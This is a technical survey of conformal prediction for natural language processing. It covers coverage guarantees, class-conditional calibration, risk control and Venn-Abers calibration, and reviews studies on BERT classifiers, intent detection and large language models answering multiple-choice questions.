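# Conformal prediction in natural language processing: which tasks have been studied, and which have not

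## How conformal prediction works on text

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a trained model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand. For example, a classifier that sorts product reviews into positive, neutral and negative ordinarily returns one label per review. With conformal prediction, it returns one, two, all three or occasionally none. If the user chooses 90%, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time on average. The size of the set is a rough measure of uncertainty.

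A classifier assigns a probability to each label, but these probabilities are often wrong. Conformal prediction takes them as input and corrects for their errors by checking them against examples whose labels are known.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the method to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. The original version, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate label of every new input, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version, trains the model once and sets some labelled data aside. Vovk developed it with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou in 2002. Computer scientists took an interest late, but that interest grew quickly.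 Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, counted 16 computer-science preprints containing the phrase "conformal prediction" in 2018 and 224 in 2023.

### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction requires a trained model, a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used in training, and a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when label y fits input x badly. For a classifier, the score is commonly one minus the probability that the model gives to y. The user also picks a tolerated error rate α.

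1. For each calibration example, compute the score of its true label.
2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off q̂. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
3. For a new text, put into the prediction set every label whose score is at most q̂.

Suppose the calibration set holds 19 reviews and α is 0.1. Then (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Say that score is 0.62. For a new review, the model gives probabilities of 0.55 for positive, 0.40 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. Each label's score is one minus its probability, so the scores are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95. Only positive and neutral score at or below 0.62, so the prediction set is {positive, neutral}. Equivalently, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.38.

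If the model had put 0.97 on positive, the set would have contained only that label. When the probabilities are nearly equal, the set can be empty. With probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, for example, every score exceeds 0.62, so no label is included. An empty set always misses the right label, but the 10% error allowance already includes such misses.

A small calibration set also limits how much certainty the user can usefully ask for. At α = 0.04, the cut-off would be the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist. The convention is then to make the cut-off infinite, so every review gets all three labels. This set always includes the correct label but does not help the user choose between them.

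### Why the guarantee holds

The central theorem puts the coverage, meaning the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, between two bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

The lower bound requires the n calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition, as do random draws without replacement from a fixed set of reviews, even though those depend on one another. The upper bound also requires that no two scores tie.

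The proof ranks the new review's score, computed for its true label, among the 19 calibration scores. All orderings of these 20 scores are equally likely, so the new score has a 1/20 probability of taking each rank. The prediction set includes the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 18 of the 20. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90%.

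For general n, the same reasoning gives a coverage of exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which lies between the two bounds. It also explains the "+1" in the cut-off. With 20 calibration reviews, using the 18th smallest score as the cut-off, because 18 is 90% of 20, would give a coverage of only 18/21, about 86%. The conformal rule uses the 19th smallest, which gives 19/21, a little over 90%.

The lower bound on coverage still holds when scores are tied, but ties can push coverage above the upper bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the excess is at most the probability that the new score equals one of the old ones. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores breaks the ties.

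The rank argument holds even if the model is bad. If the scores were random noise, the procedure would still reach 90% coverage by returning random sets of labels large enough to include the right one nine times in ten. Reporting 90% coverage at a 90% target, on test data shuffled together with the calibration data, therefore mostly shows that the code works, and the informative result is the size of the sets.

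The argument depends on the calibration examples having no special relation to the model, so it fails if the model saw them in training. Less obviously, it also fails if the user tries two models on the calibration set, keeps the better one and calibrates it on the same examples, because the chosen model suits those examples better than it suits new ones. It fails, too, if the new texts come from a different source than the calibration texts.

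The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn, and any one set gives a long-run coverage somewhat above or below it. If the examples are independent and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 19 reviews and α = 0.1, its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.065, and roughly one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many.

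### P-values and the size of sets

The same sets come out of a different calculation, one that statisticians will recognise as a hypothesis test. For each candidate label y, count how many calibration scores are at least as large as the score of y, and compute

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that the label fits the new text worse than the true labels fit nearly all the calibration texts. The prediction set contains every label with p(y) > α.

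Suppose the five largest calibration scores in the review example are 0.47, 0.53, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.91, and the other fourteen are below 0.45. Positive, with a score of 0.45, has five calibration scores above it, so its p-value is 6/20 = 0.30. Neutral, at 0.60, gets 3/20 = 0.15. Negative, at 0.95, gets 1/20 = 0.05 and is excluded at α = 0.1, as before. With p-values, the user doesn't have to fix α in advance, but the program has to keep the calibration scores to handle new texts, as Campos and colleagues point out.

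P-values can also provide a single answer with a measure of trust. The answer is the label with the highest p-value, here positive. Its credibility is that p-value, 0.30. Its confidence is one minus the highest p-value among the other labels, here 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. At α = 0.15 neutral is excluded and the set contains only positive, so a confidence of 0.85 means that the user can require up to 85% coverage and still get at most one label. Low credibility means that even the best label fits badly, perhaps because the text resembles nothing in the calibration set.

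Researchers call a conformal predictor efficient when its sets are small. The usual measure is the average number of labels per set over a batch of test texts, which can be computed without the true labels. If the true labels are known, one can also compute the observed fuzziness, which is the sum of the p-values of the wrong labels for each text, averaged over texts. Lower is better. For the review above, the sum is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 if the true label is positive. A small average set size can mislead, because two procedures with the same average may differ greatly in how their set sizes vary between easy and hard inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates insist that a good procedure gives small sets for easy inputs and large ones for hard inputs.

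### Two common scores for classifiers

The choice of nonconformity score strongly affects how the sets behave. The score in the example, one minus the probability of the label, is computed separately for each label. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a proof that this score yields the smallest sets on average, but add that the sets tend to contain the correct label too rarely for hard groups of inputs and too often for easy ones.

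The main alternative, called adaptive prediction sets, adds up probabilities. It ranks the labels from most to least probable and scores each one by the total probability of that label and all labels ranked above it. For the review, positive scores 0.55, neutral 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95, and negative 1.00. Calibration works as before, using these new scores. The prediction set is then built by adding labels from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.93, the set would again be {positive, neutral}, because positive alone would fall short. In this form, the set is never empty. A common refinement multiplies the last label's probability by a random number between 0 and 1, which keeps the sets from being larger than necessary. Another adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking, whose tiny probabilities are unreliable.

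Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, describe the simpler score as less efficient in difficult problems with many classes, which seems to conflict with a proof that its sets are the smallest. This is probably because the proof assumes accurate probabilities, which real models seldom produce. In practice, choosing between scores requires testing them.

### Coverage for each class, and for each text

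The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is the average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for some groups than for others. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups, one with 90% of the population and one with 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is 90%, which satisfies the theorem for a 90% target. Text classifiers run the same risk with rare labels. If a tenth of comments are abusive, a system could meet a 90% target while leaving the label "abusive" out of the set for every abusive comment.

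The remedy is to calibrate each class on its own, a procedure known as class-conditional, label-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction. One sorts the calibration examples by true label and computes a separate cut-off q̂(y) from the examples of each class y. Nobody knows the class of a new text, so the procedure tries each label in turn against that label's own cut-off and keeps it if s(x, y) ≤ q̂(y). The result is the stronger guarantee

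P(true label is in the set, given that the true label is y) ≥ 1 − α, for every class y

by the same rank argument applied within the class. The same trick works for groups that are visible in the input, such as the language of a comment.

Computing a separate cut-off for each class requires more calibration data, which is scarce for rare classes. If only 4 of the 19 calibration reviews are negative, the cut-off for "negative" at α = 0.1 should be the ⌈5 × 0.9⌉ = 5th smallest of 4 scores, which doesn't exist. The cut-off is therefore infinite, and "negative" goes into every set. At this α, a class needs at least 9 calibration examples for a finite cut-off, and far more for stable coverage.

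No method can in general guarantee 90% coverage for every single text and still return useful sets. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. They show that any method which guarantees coverage of 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must include every possible label at every input with probability at least 1 − α. A method that ignores the input, returning all the labels 90% of the time and none the other 10%, provides the same 90% guarantee.

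The proof starts with any distribution of data and mixes in, with a tiny probability ε, a single input with an absurd label. The guarantee also covers this altered distribution, so the method must include the absurd label at that input with probability at least 1 − α. But when ε is small enough, a calibration set of n examples almost never contains this example. The altered data then look like the original data, so the method must include the absurd label at that input under the original distribution too.

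The theorem does not strictly apply to text, because strings are discrete. Discrete inputs allow a separate cut-off for each distinct input, but hardly any review occurs twice in a calibration set, let alone the nine times needed, so this method would return every label for almost every text. Coverage for individual texts therefore requires further assumptions about the data. Without them, coverage is still possible for classes and groups large enough to calibrate.

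### Controlling other kinds of error

Many language tasks have no single correct label. A news article may belong under politics, health and Europe at once, and a prediction set that contains two of the three is only partly correct. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from missed labels to any bounded loss that never increases as the set grows.

Let λ be a setting that controls how generous the sets are: C_λ(x) contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ means a larger set. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration example i. For the news article a natural loss is the share of true labels that the set misses, 1 − |Y ∩ C_λ(x)| / |Y|, where Y is the set of true labels and the bars count members. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration examples, and B the largest value that the loss can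 take. Conformal risk control chooses

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new, exchangeable example is then at most α. (The theorem also assumes that the most generous setting always keeps the loss within α.) The term B/(n+1) stands in for the one loss nobody can see, that of the new example, at its worst possible value. In practice this correction is slight. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples, the average calibration loss has to come down to 0.0991 instead of 0.1.

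With one true label per text, the formula collapses into the ordinary procedure. Let C_λ(x) contain the labels with scores up to λ, and let the loss be 1 if the true label is missing and 0 otherwise. Then n · R̂(λ) is the number of calibration scores above λ, B is 1, and the condition reads

(number of calibration scores above λ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the same as requiring at least (n+1)(1−α) calibration scores to be at or below λ. The smallest such λ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. For the 19 reviews, at most one score can be above λ, so the smallest λ is again the 18th smallest score, 0.62.

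Requiring losses to shrink as sets grow is a serious restriction. It excludes, for instance, the share of wrong labels among those returned, which can rise or fall when a label is added to the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the formula can fail for losses of this kind, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. They suggest replacing each loss with the worst value it takes at that setting or any more generous one, which restores the guarantee but helps only if the original loss was nearly monotone. Two papers relax the condition itself. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives risk control from stability, roughly the requirement that adding the new example to the data would barely change the calibration result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a finite grid of settings, as long as the calibration set is large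 relative to the grid.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers an older way around the problem, based on hypothesis testing. The user lists candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple p-value is exp(−2n(α − R̂(λ))²) when R̂(λ) is below α, and 1 otherwise, where n is the number of calibration examples and R̂(λ) is the average loss on them. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and an average loss of 0.06, the p-value is about 0.04. Testing many settings raises the chance that at least one passes wrongly, so the procedure must keep that chance to at most δ. One way is to require a p-value below δ/N. For 100 settings and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.001, and a setting passes only if its average loss is about 0.041 or less. A less conservative way is to order the settings in advance from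 most to least promising, test each at level δ and stop at the first failure. With either method, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set that every setting that passes has a risk of at most α, so the user can choose whichever of them performs best on some other measure. The loss does not have to move in one direction as the setting changes, and the user can control several losses or tune several parameters at once. However, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and sometimes no setting passes. The guarantee also differs from that of conformal risk control, which bounds the risk on average over calibration sets, whereas Learn-then-Test bounds it for all but a fraction δ of them.

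### What makes text awkward

Step 3 of the procedure checks every possible answer against the cut-off. This works well for review classification, where each review has one of three labels. In much of language processing, however, the answer is itself a text, and there are too many possible texts to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words.

The words of a text also depend on one another. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), generates each token based on the ones before it, and Campos and colleagues consider this incompatible with exchangeability. Ashby and colleagues treat exchangeability in language as a mathematical approximation that is worth making for the guarantees it allows. Whole documents drawn at random from one collection can be exchangeable even though the words inside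 them are not, so it matters whether the guarantee applies to each word or each sentence.

The theorem concerns one true answer Y, but a question can have several good answers, each of which can be worded in many ways.

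## Classifying whole texts with one label

Sorting a whole text into one of a few classes avoids most of these difficulties. A program can list every label, each text is a single example, and each example has one label that is treated as correct. Much of the early conformal work on language dealt with such tasks, and most of that work used BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, or a model derived from it. BERT turns a text into a list of numbers rather than writing new text, and a final layer uses those numbers to compute one score per label. Developers fine-tune BERT for a task by training it further on labelled examples.

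### Film reviews and the cost of calibration data

*BERT-based conformal predictor for sentiment analysis* (Maltoudoglou, Paisios and Papadopoulos, 2020) added split conformal prediction to a BERT classifier for 50,000 film reviews. The nonconformity score is the largest gap between the model's output for a label and the ideal output, which is 1 for the true label and 0 for the other. When the two labels' probabilities add up to one, the score equals one minus the probability of the true label.

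Examples set aside for calibration can't be used for training, which could reduce accuracy. Maltoudoglou and colleagues report no substantial loss of accuracy, and prediction sets small enough for practical use. Only the smaller training set could reduce accuracy here, because with this score the label with the highest p-value is also the one with the highest probability, so the model's single best answer stays the same. The 1,000 calibration examples that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend would be only 2% of the film reviews.

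Smaller datasets are a harder test. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2021), in *Transformer-based Conformal Predictors for Paraphrase Detection*, used 5,801 pairs of sentences from news sites, labelled by whether the two sentences mean the same thing. They had 3,668 pairs for training and set a tenth of those aside for calibration. They measured accuracy with macro F1, which combines the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right with the share of that class's true cases that it finds, then averages over the classes. Over five training runs, BERT scored an average of 0.773 with all the training data, and the split conformal version scored 0.776 with 90% of it. The difference is too small to mean anything, but there is no sign that setting data aside lowered the score.

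When there are only two labels, the most doubtful texts get either empty sets or both labels, depending on whether the coverage target is below or above the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 94% of the calibration reviews right, and the score is one minus the probability it gives a label. At a 90% target, the cut-off is the score of a correctly classified review, so it is below 0.5. No new review can then receive both labels, because each would need a probability above 0.5. The most doubtful reviews get empty sets, which count towards the 10% of errors the target allows. At a 99% target, the cut-off is above 0.5, so doubtful reviews get both labels and no set is empty. An average set size just below one may therefore only mean that the target was below the classifier's accuracy. Targets above that accuracy are more informative.

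### Empty sets for strange texts

An empty set would be more useful if it signalled that a text doesn't belong in the data, but the ordinary score doesn't do this reliably. If someone gives a film-review classifier a recipe, the two probabilities still add up to one, and the model may well give 0.95 to "positive".

Density-based conformal prediction estimates p(x|y), which measures how common texts like this one are among the texts of class y, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given the text. The estimate uses the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent the text. Each class has its own cut-off. If α is 0.1, the cut-off is set so that about 90% of the class's calibration texts have a higher density. The recipe is unlike both the positive and the negative reviews, so its density falls below both cut-offs and it gets an empty set. A garbled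 review that resembles some texts of each class can exceed both cut-offs and get both labels.

Messoudi and colleagues applied this method to sentiment classification in 2020. Campos and colleagues report that coverage held up in those tests, that a noisy text received both classes, and that outliers received empty sets. These examples show the intended behaviour, but not how often it occurs. The guarantee covers only texts that resemble the calibration data, so it doesn't limit how many unrelated texts, such as recipes, receive a single label. That number depends on how good the density estimate is, and densities are hard to estimate when each text is represented by several hundred numbers.

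### Rare classes

The paraphrase data are unbalanced, with about two paraphrases for every non-paraphrase. Giovannotti and Gammerman used them to test whether standard calibration produces more errors on the rarer class, and it did. At a tolerated error rate of 50%, the overall error rate was 50%, but it was 94% for non-paraphrases and 27% for paraphrases. At tolerated rates of 55% and above, the label "not a paraphrase" appeared in no prediction set. These rates are too high for practical use, but they make the effect easy to see. With class-conditional calibration, the error rate of each class followed the tolerated rate.

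Covering each class separately makes the sets larger. One measure of this is the observed fuzziness, which is the average sum of the p-values of the wrong labels. A wrong label with a p-value of 0.135 is in the set at every α below 0.135, or 13.5% of the range from 0 to 1, so the observed fuzziness equals the number of wrong labels per set, averaged over all possible error rates. With the probability-based score, it rose from 0.114 for standard calibration to 0.135 for class-conditional calibration, an increase of 18%. This average includes many error rates of no practical interest, but class-conditional sets were also typically larger at rates up to 20%. Campos and colleagues regard the increase as small enough for practical use. That seems fair for two classes when the rarer one makes up a third of the data, but it would be riskier to assume the same for a class that makes up 1%.

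Giovannotti and Gammerman also tried cross-conformal prediction, which makes better use of scarce data. They split the training set into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine parts, with the remaining part as its calibration set. They averaged the ten p-values for each label. The fuzziness was 0.111 with standard calibration and 0.125 with class-conditional calibration, and macro F1 rose to 0.788 and 0.794, respectively. Averaging ten models probably helped as much as the extra data. Training takes ten times as long, and the split version's coverage theorem does not apply, although the observed error rates stayed close to the chosen ones. The choice of score hardly mattered, since BERT's raw outputs gave nearly the same results as the probabilities computed from them.

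Giovannotti and Gammerman also suggest using the p-values to find debatable labels, by searching for predictions with low credibility. In one test pair, both sentences report that a bomb exploded before the bomb squad arrived, but only one mentions the man it killed. The annotators had labelled the pair as different in meaning, and the model classified it as a paraphrase with a credibility of only 0.207. Campos and colleagues describe a later data-cleaning procedure by Zhan and colleagues that builds on a similar idea. The procedure calibrates on a small set of carefully checked examples, uses conformal prediction to identify suspicious labels in the larger training set, and removes or changes them. Classifiers trained on the cleaned data performed better at several levels of artificially added label noise.

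Product reviews are another case of unbalanced classes. Norinder and Norinder (2022), in *Predicting Amazon customer reviews with deep confidence using deep learning*, combined neural networks with class-conditional calibration for 12 categories of Amazon products. They tested on reviews from a later period and needed no special measures to balance the classes. Results were similar when the model came from a different product category than the test reviews. The theorem does not guarantee either finding, because reviews from another period or category need not be exchangeable with the calibration reviews. Both findings therefore reflect properties of Amazon reviews, in which customers apparently express approval in similar ways across products.

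Labelling emotions in conversation raises a further problem with exchangeability. *Reliable uncertainty estimation in emotion recognition in conversation using conformal prediction framework* applied conformal sets to a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a BERT-family model) that labels the emotion of each utterance. Utterances from one conversation tend to share a mood. If a developer shuffles all utterances before dividing them into calibration and test sets, parts of the same conversation end up in both sets, and the measured coverage may not hold for new conversations. Keeping each conversation within one set avoids this, but the effective number of calibration examples is then closer to the number of conversations than the number of utterances.

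### Venn-Abers predictors

Some applications need a probability rather than a prediction set. A spam filter, for example, might delete a message if the probability of spam is above 0.95, check with the user if the probability is somewhat lower, and otherwise do nothing. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all messages given a probability of 0.85, about 85% are spam.

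Venn-Abers predictors, a relative of conformal prediction, produce such probabilities for tasks with two labels. Like split conformal prediction, the fast version needs a trained model and a separate calibration set.

1. Compute the model's score for each calibration text and for the new text.
2. Add the new text to the calibration set with the label 0, and fit a step function that never decreases and that turns scores into the share of texts with label 1. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The value at the new text's score is p₀.
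3. Repeat this with the label 1 for the new text. The value is now p₁.

The result is the pair (p₀, p₁), which serves as a lower and an upper probability that the label is 1. Suppose the new message falls on a step with ten calibration messages, eight of them spam, and adding it doesn't change where the step begins or ends. Counting it as legitimate gives p₀ = 8/11, or 0.73, and counting it as spam gives p₁ = 9/11, or 0.82. With 100 messages on the step, 80 of them spam, the two values are 0.79 and 0.80. Unlike a single probability, the gap between the two values shows how much evidence supports the estimate.

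If the data are exchangeable, the value belonging to the true label is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. The user doesn't know which of the two values that is, but this hardly matters when they are close together. A user who needs one number can take p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.75 for the ten-message step, but this guarantee does not cover the combined number.

Giovannotti (2022), in *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn-ABERS Predictors*, tested the method on four BERT-type models and four datasets. The main measure was the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into ten bins by probability, then averages the gaps between each bin's average probability and its true share of positives, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. The ranges below cover the four models.

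| Task | Error of the original models | Error with Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|
| Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 6.2–7.5% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Is the answer to a question yes or no, given a passage? | 7.4–12.9% | 2.8–3.4% |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 10.2–10.5% | 2.5–3.1% |
| Is an extract from a film review positive? | 4.0–7.3% | 2.4–3.4% |

The error fell in all 16 cases, and it fell most on the Quora data, by far the largest dataset. Giovannotti suggests that the size of the calibration set may explain this. A small test set also inflates the measured error, because even perfect probabilities will not match the observed shares exactly when each bin holds few texts. The F1 score changed by between −0.02 and +0.01, so the loss of accuracy was again slight.

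The original models put almost all their probabilities close to 0 or 1, whereas the Venn-Abers probabilities were spread over the whole range. Giovannotti used the film-review extracts to test whether the intermediate values reflected how positive an extract was. Several people had rated each extract, and the dataset records their average rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were trained only on these averages rounded to 0 or 1. Their original probabilities explained essentially none of the variation in the unrounded ratings, while the Venn-Abers probabilities explained 20–25% of it. Calibration thus recovered some information about how positive each extract was from models trained on yes-or-no labels.

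### Intents and clarifying questions

Sets become more useful as the number of labels grows. Intent classification sorts a request to a chatbot by what the user wants, such as blocking a card or changing an address, and may involve dozens of intents. JuliaTrustworthyAI's *How to Build a Conformal Chatbot*, a software tutorial, uses 13,083 queries from bank customers, covering 77 intents, and DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa.

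If the prediction set contains one intent, the chatbot proceeds. If it contains a few, the chatbot asks the customer which one they meant, so the set size is the number of options the customer has to read. If the set is empty or very long, the chatbot can pass the case to a person.

Calibrating each intent separately, to protect rare requests, takes many examples. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration examples per intent, or 1,463 for 77 intents. The bank data have about 170 queries per intent on average for training, calibration and testing together, which is enough to meet this minimum, but a newly added intent may have too few.

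### Filtering labels before a larger model

*Conformal Predictor for Improving Zero-shot Text Classification Efficiency* (Choubey, Bai and colleagues, 2022) passes the set to a second, slower model, rather than to a person or a chatbot as in the work so far. Zero-shot classification means assigning labels for which the model has had no training examples. A common method is to write a sentence for each label, such as "this text is about sport", and have a model estimate whether the text implies it. The model has to process the text once for every label, so 64 labels require 64 computations. A fast classifier with a conformal cut-off can first remove the unlikely labels.

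The calibration data for this filter need no human labels. The filter only has to keep the label that the large model would have chosen, so Choubey and colleagues used the large model to label the calibration texts. They set α to 0.01, which means the filter should keep that label in at least 99% of cases, and the large model's final answer can change only in the rest. The 99% figure does not measure how often the label is correct. On the dataset with 64 intents, the large model, BART-large, was right only 49.3% of the time.

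The results on that dataset show how much depends on the filter:

| Filter | Labels left, of 64 | Time relative to no filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 1.00 | 49.3% |
| Words shared with each class | 47.6 | 0.79 | 49.4% |
| Similarity of word vectors | 63.4 | 1.00 | 49.3% |
| Small BERT trained on the large model's labels | 30.6 | 0.71 | 49.3% |
| Small zero-shot model | 27.7 | 0.50 | 49.7% |

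The word-vector filter keeps nearly every label, so it meets the 99% target but saves no time. The small zero-shot model halves the time and slightly improves accuracy, probably because it removes some wrong labels that the large model would have chosen.

Choubey and colleagues tested five datasets with 4 to 64 labels and report average time savings of 25.6% for BART-large and 22.2% for a smaller BERT model. These averages use the fastest filter for each dataset, picked after seeing the results. They also report that filtering cut the number of labels by about 41%, but that was with the small trained BERT filter, which saved only about 11% of BART-large's time on average. Because the filter also takes time to run, using the small zero-shot model to filter labels for the similarly fast BERT model increased the total time on every dataset and more than doubled it on one.

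The filter may change at most 1% of the answers, so accuracy should fall by at most about one percentage point on average. The drop mostly stayed within this limit, but on a dataset of flight enquiries with 17 intents, the shared-words filter lowered BART-large's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.1%. The excess may be due to chance. It may also arise because the filter's word lists come from the calibration texts, so those texts fit their classes better than new texts do and the cut-off is set too low.

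Other researchers save time within a single model. Campos and colleagues describe a method by Schuster and colleagues (2021) for stopping the computation before the last layer of the network. A small classifier estimates whether the answer at each layer already agrees with the final one. The conformal step builds a set meant to contain every layer that disagrees, and the program stops at the first layer outside it. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues (2023) used Learn-then-Test to find the pruned version of a model that needs the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy below a chosen limit. They report large reductions in computation on several text classification tasks. As with the label filter, both guarantees are relative to the full model, either to its answers or to its accuracy, so the full model's own mistakes remain.

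### From BERT to large language models

Most of these studies fall outside the more recent literature on LLMs. Ashby and colleagues reviewed 106 papers up to early 2026, excluding work that used only BERT-type models, and found no relevant papers from before 2023. Some LLM studies still address classification. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, for example, applies split conformal prediction to LLMs that identify several kinds of toxicity in a comment.

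The calibration procedure stays the same for an LLM, but the score is harder to obtain. A fine-tuned BERT has one output per label, whereas an LLM asked to classify a review generates the label as text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It can give the same answer as "Positive", "favourable" or "The review is positive". A developer can restrict the comparison to the probabilities of a few chosen label words. Companies that offer LLMs only as an online service often withhold these probabilities, so the developer has to estimate them, for instance by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

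## Multiple-choice questions answered by large language models

The wording problem disappears if the prompt labels the possible answers with letters and asks for one letter. The LLM then has to produce only one token, and the developer can read the probability it assigns to each letter.

### From letters to sets

The procedure turns a model that writes text into an ordinary classifier.

1. Write a prompt with the question and the options A to D, ending in words such as "The correct answer is option:".
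2. Take the model's logits (its raw scores for the next token) for the four letters only, and convert them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of A is exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)), where z_A is the logit of A.
3. Calibrate on questions with known answers and build the sets as for any other classifier, with one minus the letter's probability as the score.

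The second step ignores the probability of every other token, such as the first word of an explanation or a refusal.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tried this with LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The questions came from 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions with four options each. Every prompt included one solved example, and the letter probabilities were averages over ten prompts with different examples. For each subject, half the questions served for calibration and half for testing, over 100 random splits. Coverage reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects, but the sets were large:

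| Subject | Letters per set, 90% target | Letters per set, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Letters picked at random | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The last row is a calculated baseline. Including each of the four letters with probability 0.9, without reading the question, gives 90% coverage with 3.6 letters on average. LLaMA-13B did no better in formal logic and college chemistry.

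### Accuracy and certainty

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed ranking LLMs by the size of their prediction sets as well as by accuracy. They recast five tasks as multiple choice, with 10,000 questions each: exam questions from MMLU, reading comprehension, choosing the most likely continuation of an event (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a news article. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct.

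With a coverage target of 90%, actual coverage for 11 models with 6 to 14 billion parameters ranged from 89.6% to 95.3%. Averaged over the five tasks, Qwen-14B had the highest accuracy (74.0%) and the smallest prediction sets (2.17 options), while Falcon-7B had the lowest accuracy (24.8%) and the largest sets (3.75 options).

The finding that Ye and colleagues stress is that a more accurate model can be less certain. In the five-task averages, however, the two rankings are almost the same, and only InternLM-7B is out of place. The evidence for the claim comes from single tasks, where Ye and colleagues single out four pairs of models. Their set sizes are averages over two nonconformity scores, one minus the probability and adaptive prediction sets. With the first score alone, three of the four reversals disappear:

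| Task | More accurate model | Less accurate model | Set sizes, both scores averaged | Set sizes, one minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B (43.7%) | MPT-7B (24.4%) | 3.63 and 3.59 | 3.54 and 3.62 |
| MMLU | Qwen-7B (55.2%) | Llama-2-7B (45.6%) | 3.26 and 3.20 | 2.82 and 3.05 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen-14B (91.0%) | Yi-6B (76.5%) | 2.02 and 1.88 | 1.01 and 1.53 |
| Summaries | InternLM-7B (34.4%) | Falcon-7B (24.7%) | 4.47 and 3.92 | 4.43 and 3.93 |

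For Qwen-14B on HellaSwag, the simple score gives sets that average 1.01 options and cover 91.4% of the answers. Adaptive prediction sets average 3.03 options and cover 99.2%, far above the target. Ye and colleagues left out the random refinement of the adaptive score, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.97 gets a score of 0.97. A model that is usually confident and right therefore has a cut-off close to 1, which produces large sets when it is less confident. If even the top option's score exceeds the cut-off, the set would be empty, but the program includes the top option anyway, which adds coverage that the calibration did not allow for.

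The summary task is the exception. Only four options are ever correct, so random guessing among them needs an average of 3.6 options per set. InternLM-7B's sets are larger than that because they often include "I don't know" or "None of the above".

Ye and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions tends to enlarge its prediction sets, and that Qwen-72B had larger sets than Qwen-14B on two tasks despite higher accuracy. Both comparisons use the same average of two scores, so they should be read with the same caution.

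Calibration kept coverage more consistent across tasks than a method based on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Ye and colleagues converted the entropy of InternLM-7B's answers into a number of options to return. The resulting sets had the same average size as the conformal sets, 3.4 options, but their coverage ranged from 83% to 96% depending on the task, compared with 90–93% for the conformal sets.

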